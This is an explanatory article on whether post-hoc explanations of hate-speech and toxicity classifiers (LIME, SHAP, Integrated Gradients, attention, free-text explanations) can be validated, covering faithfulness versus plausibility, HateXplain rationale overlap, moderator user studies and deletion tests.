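# Can explanations of harmful-content classifiers be validated?

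## What would make an explanation of a moderation decision true of the classifier?

A harmful-content classifier is a program that takes a post, a comment or an image and returns a number for how likely it is to be hate speech, abuse, nudity or some other material that a platform restricts. Platforms run such programs on what their users upload and act on the result: an item stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. (The Oversight Board rules on disputed content decisions at Meta.)

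A classifier's score comes without a reason, so engineers have written software that gives one by highlighting words, laying a heatmap over an image or writing a few sentences. These are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the decision or on request. They are easy to produce but hard to check, because an explanation can give a good reason for restricting a post and still be wrong about the classifier, whose score may have depended on something else.

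### From post to flag

Most current text classifiers split a post into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. A neural network revises these lists layer by layer, so that each token's numbers come to depend on the tokens around it. A final step, the classification head, turns the result into a verdict. Dhara and Sheth (2026) built a typical classifier in *Beyond Accuracy*. They attached a classification head to RoBERTa-base, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and trained the combined model on 20,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, a collection from 50 news websites.

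The head's raw output, call it z, can be any number. Detoxify, a family of ready-made toxicity classifiers, squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives 0.50 and a z of 2.2 gives 0.90. People call p a probability, which is a little generous. Perspective API, the free toxicity scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, also returns a number between 0 and 1, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that it does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. Jigsaw normalised the scores against an even split of toxic and non-toxic text, which few real comment sections resemble. A 0.90 from Perspective therefore does not mean that nine in ten such comments are toxic. (The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition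 Period*.)

The system flags a post if its score p is at or above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Dhara and Sheth used 0.5, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses 0.6 for Detoxify, and the comment software in the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* defaults to 0.8 for Perspective. Coral's software warns a commenter whose text exceeds the threshold, lets them edit it, and sends the comment to a moderator if the new version still scores too high. Other systems use two thresholds and send people only the posts that score between them. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyzes this arrangement mathematically. Moderation systems built on language models can also apply thresholds to a score. *FlexGuard* (2026) uses a risk score from 0 to 100, with thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement.

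Highlighted words explain a classifier's score, but not the threshold for flagging a comment, which people choose separately. A comment that scores 0.65 is flagged at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8, even though the same words are highlighted. An explanation also can't be true of a classifier if it relies on information the classifier never received. The classifiers in *"You" Is Not Toxic* receive only the first 256 tokens of a comment, without the comment it replies to. If a written explanation of one of their flags cites the conversation, we know it is false without running an experiment, but most explanations are harder to check.

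Lowering the cut flags more harmful posts and more harmless ones. Raising it flags fewer of both, sometimes drastically fewer. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that on HateXplain, a collection of social-media posts with hate-speech labels, a model called Laya Direct reached 72.3% precision (the share of its flags that were right) but 6.1% recall (the share of harmful posts that it caught). Dhara and Sheth's classifier was better balanced. On 4,000 test comments, it correctly passed 3,566 and correctly flagged 196, but it also flagged 118 harmless comments (false positives) and missed 120 toxic ones (false negatives). More than a third of its flags were therefore wrong. Its accuracy was 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 92%, because only 316 of the comments were toxic.

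A false positive means that someone loses a post, reach or an account for something the rules allow. Meta's *False Positive Volume* counts such cases to measure how enforcement mistakes affect users. The Hill's *Meta says harmless content is mistakenly taken down ‘too often’* reports that in December 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, conceded that the company took down harmless content too often and penalised too many people unfairly. These mistakes affect some users more than others. Hartmann and colleagues collect findings that Perspective labelled counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) as hateful and over-flagged slurs that the targeted groups use among themselves, while it systematically missed hate that readers recognise only from background knowledge.

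A false negative leaves abuse visible to its target. *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of women aged 15 to 29 in which 41% had censored themselves to avoid online harassment; of those, 21% had stopped using social media. The survey covered harassment in general, not just posts that a classifier had missed, but it suggests how a missed post can affect its target.

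### Two explanations of one score

In an invented example, a classifier gives the post "These idiots let Muslims pray here" a score of 0.90 for hate. One piece of explanation software highlights "idiots" (explanation X), and another highlights "Muslims" (explanation Y).

Y could be true of the classifier even though X seems a better reason to restrict the post. An insult is a familiar reason for restriction, whereas the name of a religious group also appears in sermons, news reports and holiday greetings. But classifiers have reacted to identity words before. Hartmann and colleagues recall that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity. If the abusive posts in the training data mention Muslims often and the harmless ones rarely, the word predicts the label, and a network can come to depend on it. A feature that predicts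 the label in the training data without being a proper reason for it is called a shortcut. Words that name social groups (identity terms) are a common kind.

The flag may well be right, since many moderators would find the post hostile to Muslims whichever word produced the score. So neither the correctness of the decision nor the wording of the post shows which explanation is true of the model. The score may also depend on the two words together, in which case each explanation is incomplete.

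### What each kind of explanation computes

Most explanations of text classifiers are attributions, which assign each word a number for its contribution to the score. The software displays these numbers as stronger or weaker highlighting. Attribution methods differ in how they define "contribution".

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one post. It makes many copies of the post with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and looks for the weighted sum of words that best reproduces the scores. Copies closer to the original count for more, and only a limited number of words can have a weight. Those weights are the explanation. Because the missing words are chosen at random, a second run can give somewhat different weights, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019)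 treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give each word the average difference that it makes when one adds it to every possible subset S of the other words:

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

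Here n is the number of words and f is the score. Suppose, with invented figures, that "stupid referee" scores 0.65, "stupid" alone 0.55, "referee" alone 0.05 and an empty text 0.05. Adding "stupid" raises the score by 0.50 when it comes first and by 0.60 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.55. The same calculation gives "referee" a value of 0.05. The two values add up to 0.60, which is the difference between the scores of the full phrase and the empty text, and the method guarantees this for any text. A 20-word post has over a million subsets of words, so in practice the software approximates the values from a sample. It also needs a way to represent missing words, because most classifiers cannot process a text with gaps. Lundberg and Lee average the score over the words that might have appeared there, usually assuming for simplicity that words occur independently of one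 another.

Integrated Gradients works inside the network. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one nudges an input, and the trouble with a plain gradient is that it can be zero where the score has levelled off, even if the word did much to raise it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, a list of zeros in place of the words) to the actual input x:

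IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

These attributions also sum to the difference between the post's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that this is the only method in its class that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result is a weaker reason to prefer the method than it sounds.

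Attention weights need no extra computation. In a transformer, the type of network behind RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT, each layer recomputes a token's numbers as a mix of all the tokens' numbers, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. Researchers have disputed whether these weights explain anything since Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that quite different weights could yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on one's definition of explanation, and that the substitute weights did badly on a diagnostic test. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained classifiers and found that attention predicts a word's importance, but noisily.

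*Grad-CAM* (2016) is a standard heatmap method for images. It produces a coarse map of the regions that raised a class score, using the gradients of that score with respect to the last convolutional layer, the final stage of the network that preserves where things are in the picture.

A free-text explanation is a reason written by a language model, which may also have made the decision. The model generates the text when asked for reasons, without any step that measures what contributed to the decision. In *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked four language models whether texts were toxic and why. The models' reasons seemed plausible at first, but their answers became inconsistent when the researchers asked how each reason related to the verdict.

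Attribution methods can disagree even when they are applied correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole result to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley calculation gives each input half, because neither raises the result without the other. Both answers are defensible even though the function is completely known, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them somewhat subjective. A classifier whose score rose only when a post contained both an insult and a group name would pose the same problem for X and Y.

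The gap can be wider on real classifiers. Attanasio and colleagues trained BERT to detect misogyny and found that it flagged "You are a smart woman". With attributions scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1 across the sentence, SHAP gave "woman" 0.78, while Integrated Gradients gave it −0.20, which counts the word as evidence against misogyny. Deleting "woman" lowered the predicted probability of misogyny by 0.48, which better supports SHAP's attribution for this sentence. Attention didn't help, because one map concentrated on the word "a" and others from the same network showed different patterns. The researchers examined only a few sentences, several of which they wrote themselves, so their results show that the methods can conflict but not how often either one is right. Dhara and Sheth ran the same two methods on their RoBERTa classifier and found that SHAP concentrated on a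 few explicit words while Integrated Gradients spread its attributions widely. They chose to inspect cases by eye rather than measure agreement with the model, so their comparison doesn't show which method was accurate.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. If the 0.90 came from the word "Muslims", explanation X is plausible but unfaithful, and explanation Y is faithful, though most readers would find it implausible.

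Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the program's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, because an obviously poor one would at least have made her cautious. Moderation decisions have the same structure, though less is at stake in each one.

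No explanation short enough to read can be completely faithful to the classifier, whose full description would be its millions of parameters. The example post has six words, so there are only 64 ways to highlight some, all or none of them, and many different computations must share each one. Every short explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic can find an input on which it doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to stop proving methods unfaithful by counterexample and to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks and on which kinds of input. This seems right, but in moderation an explanation method could do well on ordinary insults and badly on posts that name a religion, and an average over both would hide the difference.

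The degree is hard to measure because a trained network comes with no answer key. Nobody wrote a rule that "idiots" counts for so much and "Muslims" for so much; training adjusted the parameters until the outputs fitted the labels. Annotators can report why they found a post hateful, but not why the network classified it as it did. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues knew of no experiment that could reliably distinguish an odd attribution caused by a faulty method from one caused by a model that really is odd. Explanation Y could likewise come from a broken method or from a working method applied to a biased classifier.

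So every check is indirect and relies on some assumption about how explanations relate to behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg find three such assumptions in the literature. The first is that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be wrong about one of them. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives similar outputs. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently of each other, and tests that delete the highlighted words depend on it. None of these is safe to assume. The third is false if the example's score depends on the combination of "idiots" and "Muslims".

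### Who needs the explanation, and for what

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what a person will do with it. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust in a model, and a moderator has to decide whether to trust a single prediction. She has perhaps a minute to spend on the example post in her queue, and two possible actions. Suppose she sees explanation X and it is false. She confirms the flag because of the insult, although the insult may not break any rule against hate. She never asks whether the post attacks Muslims, which is the question that should decide the matter.

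The user who wrote the post wants to contest the decision or avoid another one. In the European Union, the platform must give him a statement of reasons, a notice explaining why it restricted his post. If the explanation blames "idiots", he will argue in his appeal that the word was aimed at the local council, or he will replace it and post again, as Coral's software prompts commenters to do. But if the score came from "Muslims", the edit may achieve nothing, and he will be appealing over a word that played no part in the decision. An explanation that leaves out half of the cause can lead to the same problems.

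Developers care less about a single post than about what its explanation reveals about the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it showed this implausible reliance on headers. A method that favoured sensible-looking words would have hidden the problem, and developers could have deployed the classifier. But if a feature appears in an explanation only because of the explanation method, the team could spend weeks rebalancing its data to correct a bias that the classifier does not have.

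Finally, an auditor has to account for a pattern across many posts, often from outside the company. Hartmann and colleagues write that researchers could measure Perspective's disparities between groups but could not trace the causes, because Jigsaw disclosed too little about its data and annotation. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, so an explanation that was faithful to the earlier model may not have been faithful to the later one. An auditor can tolerate some random error in individual explanations if she samples enough posts, but a larger sample does not correct errors that all run in the same direction. A method that always ranked the insult above the identity term would make a biased classifier appear unbiased.

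## What do people's judgements of an explanation show?

The simplest way to check an explanation is to read it beside the post and decide whether it makes sense. Dhara and Sheth did this because they could connect failures in individual cases directly to moderation work. Their RoBERTa classifier made many errors, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of only 0.62 on toxic comments. They picked confident predictions, both right and wrong, and looked at the words that SHAP and Integrated Gradients had marked.

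In some false positives, SHAP put most of the weight on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term. Dhara and Sheth concluded that the classifier relied too heavily on such words. They may be right, but this assumes SHAP's attributions are accurate. If SHAP tends to concentrate weight on a few words regardless of how the classifier works, it could produce the same highlights for a classifier that used the whole sentence.

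Integrated Gradients has the opposite problem. For one comment that the classifier correctly passed, the words with the highest attributions were "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165), and a fragment of a web address was also on the list. Dhara and Sheth interpret such a wide spread as sensitivity to context, but it could equally be noise. The attributions would look the same whether the network relied on "to" or the method assigned high scores to words that had little effect. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more reliable, since some heatmap methods produce much the same image after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

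Reading explanations is still a good way to find hypotheses, since a strange highlight gives a developer something to test. But reading can't also serve as the test, because the reader can only compare the explanation with her own idea of a good reason.

### When the methods disagree

A careful reader might run several explanation methods and trust whatever they agree on. This is ordinary practice, according to Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed at American technology and financial companies, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, which mean different things in LIME and SHAP. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted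 for or against the prediction.

Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations, A and B, have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement is stricter and counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method ranks "idiots", "Muslims", "let" and another ranks "Muslims", "idiots", "let", their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

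The researchers then applied six methods to a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. That is less severe than it sounds, because two lists of the same 11 words in random order would score only about 0.09 on average, but the researchers also found severe disagreement on their other measures. The network was of an older type and did not classify hate speech, so the figures don't carry over directly to moderation. However, the two methods that Attanasio and colleagues ran on their misogyny classifier disagreed just as clearly.

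In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a program that predicts reoffending, and asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. In about a third of the answers, participants cited the theory behind a method or how recently it had been published, and in another 32% they cited their intuition about which features should matter. Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreements, and only two proposed measuring fidelity to the model.

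Choosing an explanation method by intuition amounts to selecting for plausibility. A team that runs six methods and keeps the one whose highlights look right will tend to get an explanation that fits its expectations, even if the classifier is biased and doesn't work as the team expects.

Agreement among methods is weak evidence too. In the news experiment, the plain gradient and a variant that multiplies it by the input shared 61% of their top words, but this is unsurprising because the second calculation is built on the first. Developers can also train a model for agreement among explanation methods, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something they can control this way. If a model was trained to make two methods agree, their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

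### Overlap with human rationales

A more systematic check than one reader's impression is to compare an explanation with words that many annotators marked in advance. A human rationale is the set of words an annotator marked as the reason for a label, and an explanation scores highly if it picks out the same words. The usual reference for hate speech is *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset built from 20,148 posts on Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network.

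They found the posts by searching for words on lists of hateful and offensive vocabulary. They recruited crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, tried out 621 on 20 posts each and kept 253. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted, and the researchers used the majority's answers. They set aside 919 posts on which all three workers chose different labels. For posts labelled hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify the label. The workers highlighted between five and six words per post on average, while the average post in the collection had 23.

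Mathew and colleagues score an explanation by taking its five highest-rated words and comparing them with the human marks. Token F1 counts single words:

precision = shared words / words the explanation marks

recall = shared words / words the annotators mark

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

IoU-F1 compares whole spans of text using intersection over union (IoU), the number of words that two spans share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Two spans match only if this ratio exceeds 0.5, and the F1 score is calculated from the matches. The threshold is demanding, since two five-word spans must share at least four words to match. Sharing three gives a ratio of only 3/7.

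Suppose the annotators marked only "idiots" in "These idiots let Muslims pray here", the invented post that scored 0.90. Explanation X, which highlights "idiots", then has perfect precision and recall, so its token F1 is 1. Explanation Y, which highlights "Muslims", has a token F1 of 0.

If the 0.90 came entirely from the word "Muslims", because the classifier had learned a shortcut, the two overlap scores would stay the same. The formula compares the software's words with the annotators' words and doesn't use the classifier's calculation. X's false explanation therefore gets full marks, while Y's true one gets zero. The more a classifier depends on features that no annotator would accept as a reason, the lower a faithful explanation of it must score. An auditor who picked an explanation method by overlap would choose the one least likely to show her the shortcut.

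Annotators may also mark the group name, because hate speech targets a group. In HateXplain, the most common content words in the hate rationales are two slurs and a name for Muslims. If the annotators had marked both "idiots" and "Muslims", X and Y would each have a token F1 of 0.67, so the measure could not distinguish them. Worse, a classifier that flags any mention of Muslims, even in holiday greetings, could be credited with relying on the right word in hateful posts. The annotators' marks show that a word is part of the reason a particular post is hateful, but they can't show that the classifier treats it that way.

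Overlap with people's judgements is more useful once other evidence has shown that an explanation method is faithful. A low score then indicates that the classifier relies on words that people would not accept as reasons. Otherwise, a low score could equally come from an unfaithful method.

#### What happened when networks trained on the rationales

HateXplain also lets us examine the gap more directly, because Mathew and colleagues trained two kinds of network in two ways. One version learned from the labels alone, and the other learned from both the labels and the rationales, with a penalty whenever its attention weights differed from the annotators' marks. The table gives token F1 and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the predicted class's probability drops without the highlighted words. A larger drop counts as a more faithful explanation. BiRNN is an older kind of network that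 processes a post word by word in both directions.

| Network and explanation method | Token F1, trained on labels | Token F1, labels and rationales | Comprehensiveness, trained on labels | Comprehensiveness, labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, attention | 0.369 | 0.506 | 0.278 | 0.281 |
| BiRNN, LIME | 0.386 | 0.407 | 0.308 | 0.343 |
| BERT, attention | 0.497 | 0.411 | 0.447 | 0.424 |
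| BERT, LIME | 0.468 | 0.452 | 0.436 | 0.500 |

In the BiRNN, the extra training made the attention weights match human marks much more closely, while comprehensiveness hardly changed. LIME, which works only from the classifier's outputs, gained just 0.02 in overlap on the same network. The training therefore seems to have mostly improved the attention map itself, which is what it rewarded. With LIME on BERT, overlap with human marks fell slightly while comprehensiveness improved. These are single figures without error margins, and deletion tests have weaknesses, but the results suggest that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge in real hate-speech classifiers as well as in invented examples.

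Higher accuracy didn't mean higher overlap either. BERT trained on rationales was the most accurate network at 69.8%, but the BiRNN trained on rationales had the best overlap scores, with an accuracy of 62.9%. Mathew and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is not enough and that a slightly less accurate model with much higher plausibility and faithfulness might sometimes be better. This advice is easier to accept for faithfulness than for plausibility. The rationales were still useful for training in these experiments, since networks that learned from them were less biased against the groups mentioned in the posts.

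#### How reliable the human marks are

Even as a record of human reasons, the rationales need to be read with some care. Mathew and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for their annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is modest, though they note that earlier hate-speech collections had much lower values. They also tried to have each post highlighted by the workers who had labelled it but did not always manage to, so some rationales are one person's guess at what justified another person's label.

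The labels have problems too. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model that disagreed with HateXplain's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these disagreements and judged 335 of them problematic, including posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, the result can't be turned into an error rate for the whole collection, but it casts doubt on treating the marks as an answer key. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (January 2026) still credited the collection with supplying the "ground truth of explainability", although the collection records what crowdworkers thought, which is ground truth for plausibility at best.

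### Do explanations help moderators?

Overlap scores also don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainability and Hate Speech* with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 posts in three blocks of 800. In one block they saw only the post. In another they also saw the policy rule it supposedly broke, which the researchers call a generic explanation. In the third they saw the post with a structured explanation, which tagged parts of the post by their role. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would be tagged as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

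The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Structured explanations saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, after the researchers adjusted for post length and differences between individuals. Generic explanations made no measurable difference. With the tags, nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, 13 did not change and three became slower. Those three had all seen the tagged posts first, when they were still getting used to the material. Afterwards, 84% of the moderators said they preferred the structured explanations, and only 8% had used the generic ones consistently.

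These results don't show whether a classifier's explanations are faithful, because the tags came from an annotated dataset rather than a classifier. Calabrese and colleagues improved the tags by hand, since the best model in the literature got such structures right only about half the time (its F1 score was 53%). That was a sound way to test how much a good explanation would help, but a platform that used a real model's explanations could not count on the same 7.4%.

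The researchers did plant some errors. In each block, 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. Moderators' accuracy did not fall significantly on either kind. This is reassuring about harmless posts but less so about wrong explanations, because a moderator who believed a wrong explanation of a hateful post would still have confirmed the flag, which counted as a correct answer.

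*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) used posts on which explanations had more room to help or mislead. The study recruited 454 crowdworkers to judge 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten only looked toxic. Each participant saw either no explanation, the name of the targeted group, an expert's written explanation of the implied stereotype, or a similar explanation written by the language model GPT-3.5. The experts' explanations raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, and GPT-3.5's raised it by 2.4. Participants who saw either kind of written explanation took four or five seconds longer per post.

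Only 60% of GPT-3.5's explanations of the subtly toxic posts were correct, and the wrong ones misled participants. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same thing, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 described it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Among participants who read this explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

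The participants did not seem to notice the difference in quality. Of those who read the experts' explanations, 78.1% agreed that these had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 77.1% of those who read GPT-3.5's. A company that relied on this question to compare the two sources would have found them about equally good. The study used only 30 posts, which the researchers chose themselves, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

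### Can readers tell when an explanation is false?

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 explain verdicts that they had chosen in advance. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, half of which the original annotators had disagreed about, and told GPT-3 to explain why each one was hateful and also why it was not. GPT-3 produced both explanations. They can't both be true accounts of one decision, and in fact GPT-3 had not decided whether the tweet was hateful before writing either of them.

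The 2,400 participants rated how hateful the tweets were on a scale from 1 to 5, some without an explanation and others with one. Tweets labelled non-hateful averaged 3.16 without an explanation. The average rose to 3.64 with a GPT-3 explanation of why they were hateful and fell to 2.73 with one of why they were not. Participants rated the false explanations of why these tweets were hateful 3.91 out of 5 for fluency and 3.37 for persuasiveness. When they saw both explanations side by side, the average stayed close to 3.16.

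Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused readers to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. This figure is less reliable because it counts tweets on which the majority of three raters differed from the majority of three other raters who had seen no explanation. With so few raters and often ambiguous tweets, some verdicts would have differed even without explanations. The shift in the averages is stronger evidence, and is enough to show that a persuasive explanation can move readers in whichever direction its author was told to argue.

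In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis from LUT University in Finland, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate explanations of 100 hate-speech classifications by BERT. They saw BERT's classification without an explanation, an explanation by a GPT model working alone, one by a GPT model that was given BERT's classification, and one that also drew on SHAP scores. They rated each for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, giving 9,600 ratings in total. All the GPT explanations scored higher than the classification alone on all three scales. When BERT had misclassified a post, trustworthiness ratings were still 96 to 98% as high as when it was correct.

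Aziz then compared the participants' faithfulness ratings with a measure of actual faithfulness and found almost no correlation (below 0.03). He concludes that people can't reliably distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. However, he measured actual faithfulness by agreement with HateXplain's human rationales, which is a measure of plausibility. The result therefore shows only that the eight participants' ratings did not track how closely the explanations matched earlier annotators' rationales. The participants might still have been able to detect an explanation that misdescribed BERT. The finding about trust doesn't depend on this measure and is more worrying, although it also comes from only eight people.

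Readers probably can't detect such an explanation by eye, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, so their faithfulness ratings must come from the explanation's style and their own opinion of the post. Many readers may not even be looking for faithfulness. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) showed 15 AI researchers a range of machine-written explanations of abusive texts and asked what a good one would be like. Eleven wanted it to be coherent with human reasoning, and three with the model's. One participant wanted an explanation that would "guide my own reasoning". That is a sensible thing to want from a moderation tool, but such a reader's ratings don't measure faithfulness.

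The same participants rated usefulness 48% lower and trustworthiness 64% lower after they had seen real examples, and they rejected 39% of the reference explanations that the researchers had derived from human annotations. Experts may be more sceptical than Aziz's readers, or the smaller language models in this study may have written worse explanations.

### Predicting the classifier

Human judgements come closer to measuring an explanation's faithfulness when experimenters ask people to predict what the classifier will do, rather than whether they like the explanation. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how well a person can work out the model's output with the help of its explanations.

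In a hypothetical trial, three groups of readers see the same ten posts with the classifier's verdicts. The first group sees no explanations, the second sees explanations that highlight insults, as X does, and the third sees explanations that highlight group names, as Y does. Everyone then predicts the verdicts on new posts without any explanation. One new post is "Muslims celebrate the end of Ramadan tonight". Readers who have learned from X will expect the classifier to pass it, and readers who have learned from Y will expect a flag. The experimenter runs the classifier on the new posts and counts the correct predictions in each group.

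The benefit of an explanation is the difference that it makes to these predictions:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If, with invented figures, the first group predicts 60% of the verdicts correctly, the second 50% and the third 85%, X has a gain of −10 percentage points and Y a gain of 25. Y scores higher, although most readers would find it less convincing. Ratings could not have produced this result because they have no right answer, while these predictions are scored against the classifier's own output.

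The test has to rule out easy ways to score well. If the classifier agrees with ordinary opinion on nine posts in ten, a reader can score 90% by ignoring the explanations and judging the posts herself, so the test needs plenty of posts on which the classifier is wrong or surprising. Written explanations can also reveal the verdict. If an explanation opens with "This post is hateful because", anyone can predict the verdict on that post, even if the explanation contains nothing true about how the model reached it. The readers in the example therefore have to predict verdicts on new posts.

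Simulatability is still not the same as faithfulness. An explanation can help people predict a classifier's output without naming the cause. If nearly all the flagged posts in a test contain both an insult and a group name, readers who watch for insults will do as well as readers who watch for group names. An accurate explanation can also fail the test because people can't use it. Integrated Gradients may be right to spread the score over 20 words, but few readers could predict the classifier's output from 20 small numbers. An attribution also describes only one post. The word "Muslims" may have raised the score there but have no effect in another sentence, so a reader who generalised from a correct attribution would predict wrongly.

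In none of the trials described above did the participants have to predict a classifier's verdict. They judged the post, the explanation or both.

### Effects that only people can reveal

Platforms still have reason to ask people about explanations, because an explanation can be entirely faithful and still slow moderators down, upset them or push them towards a worse decision. No measurement on the classifier will reveal these effects.

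Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, looked for such effects in 283 crowdworkers. The participants judged 12 tweets that a RoBERTa classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, six of them wrongly. One group saw no explanation, another saw LIME highlights, and a third saw counterfactuals, which were versions of the tweets with small edits that changed the classifier's verdict. Everyone rated six negative feelings on five-point scales before and after the task. The total rose by 3.42 points in the group without explanations and by 1.70 in the group with highlights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without taking in the whole insult.

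Participants who saw the counterfactuals, by contrast, came to agree more with biased statements about China and South Korea, by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the group without explanations. These effects are small to moderate and the study measured several outcomes, so they need replicating. One counterfactual removed only the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from an abusive tweet about Chinese people and left the abuse in place. The classifier did pass the edited tweet, so the explanation was accurate about what would change the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues think it may also have increased agreement by leading readers to think the remaining insult was acceptable.

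## Does the score change when the highlighted words are removed?

If the word "Muslims" produced the 0.90 in the invented example, removing it from the post should lower the score. A deletion test checks this by removing the words that an explanation names, running the classifier again and measuring the change in its score. Nobody has to judge whether the words look like good reasons, so the test can favour an explanation that most readers would reject.

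The two standard measures come from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, give them in this form:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without R)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R alone)

Here x is the post, R is the set of highlighted words, ŷ is the class that the classifier predicts for the whole post, and p is the probability that it gives to that class. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because the highlighted words should produce most of the score on their own. (The name is confusing, since words that suffice get a low number.)

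The example post gives these invented scores:

| Text that the classifier receives | Score |
|---|---|
| These idiots let Muslims pray here | 0.90 |
| These let Muslims pray here | 0.86 |
| These idiots let pray here | 0.30 |
| idiots | 0.35 |
| Muslims | 0.78 |

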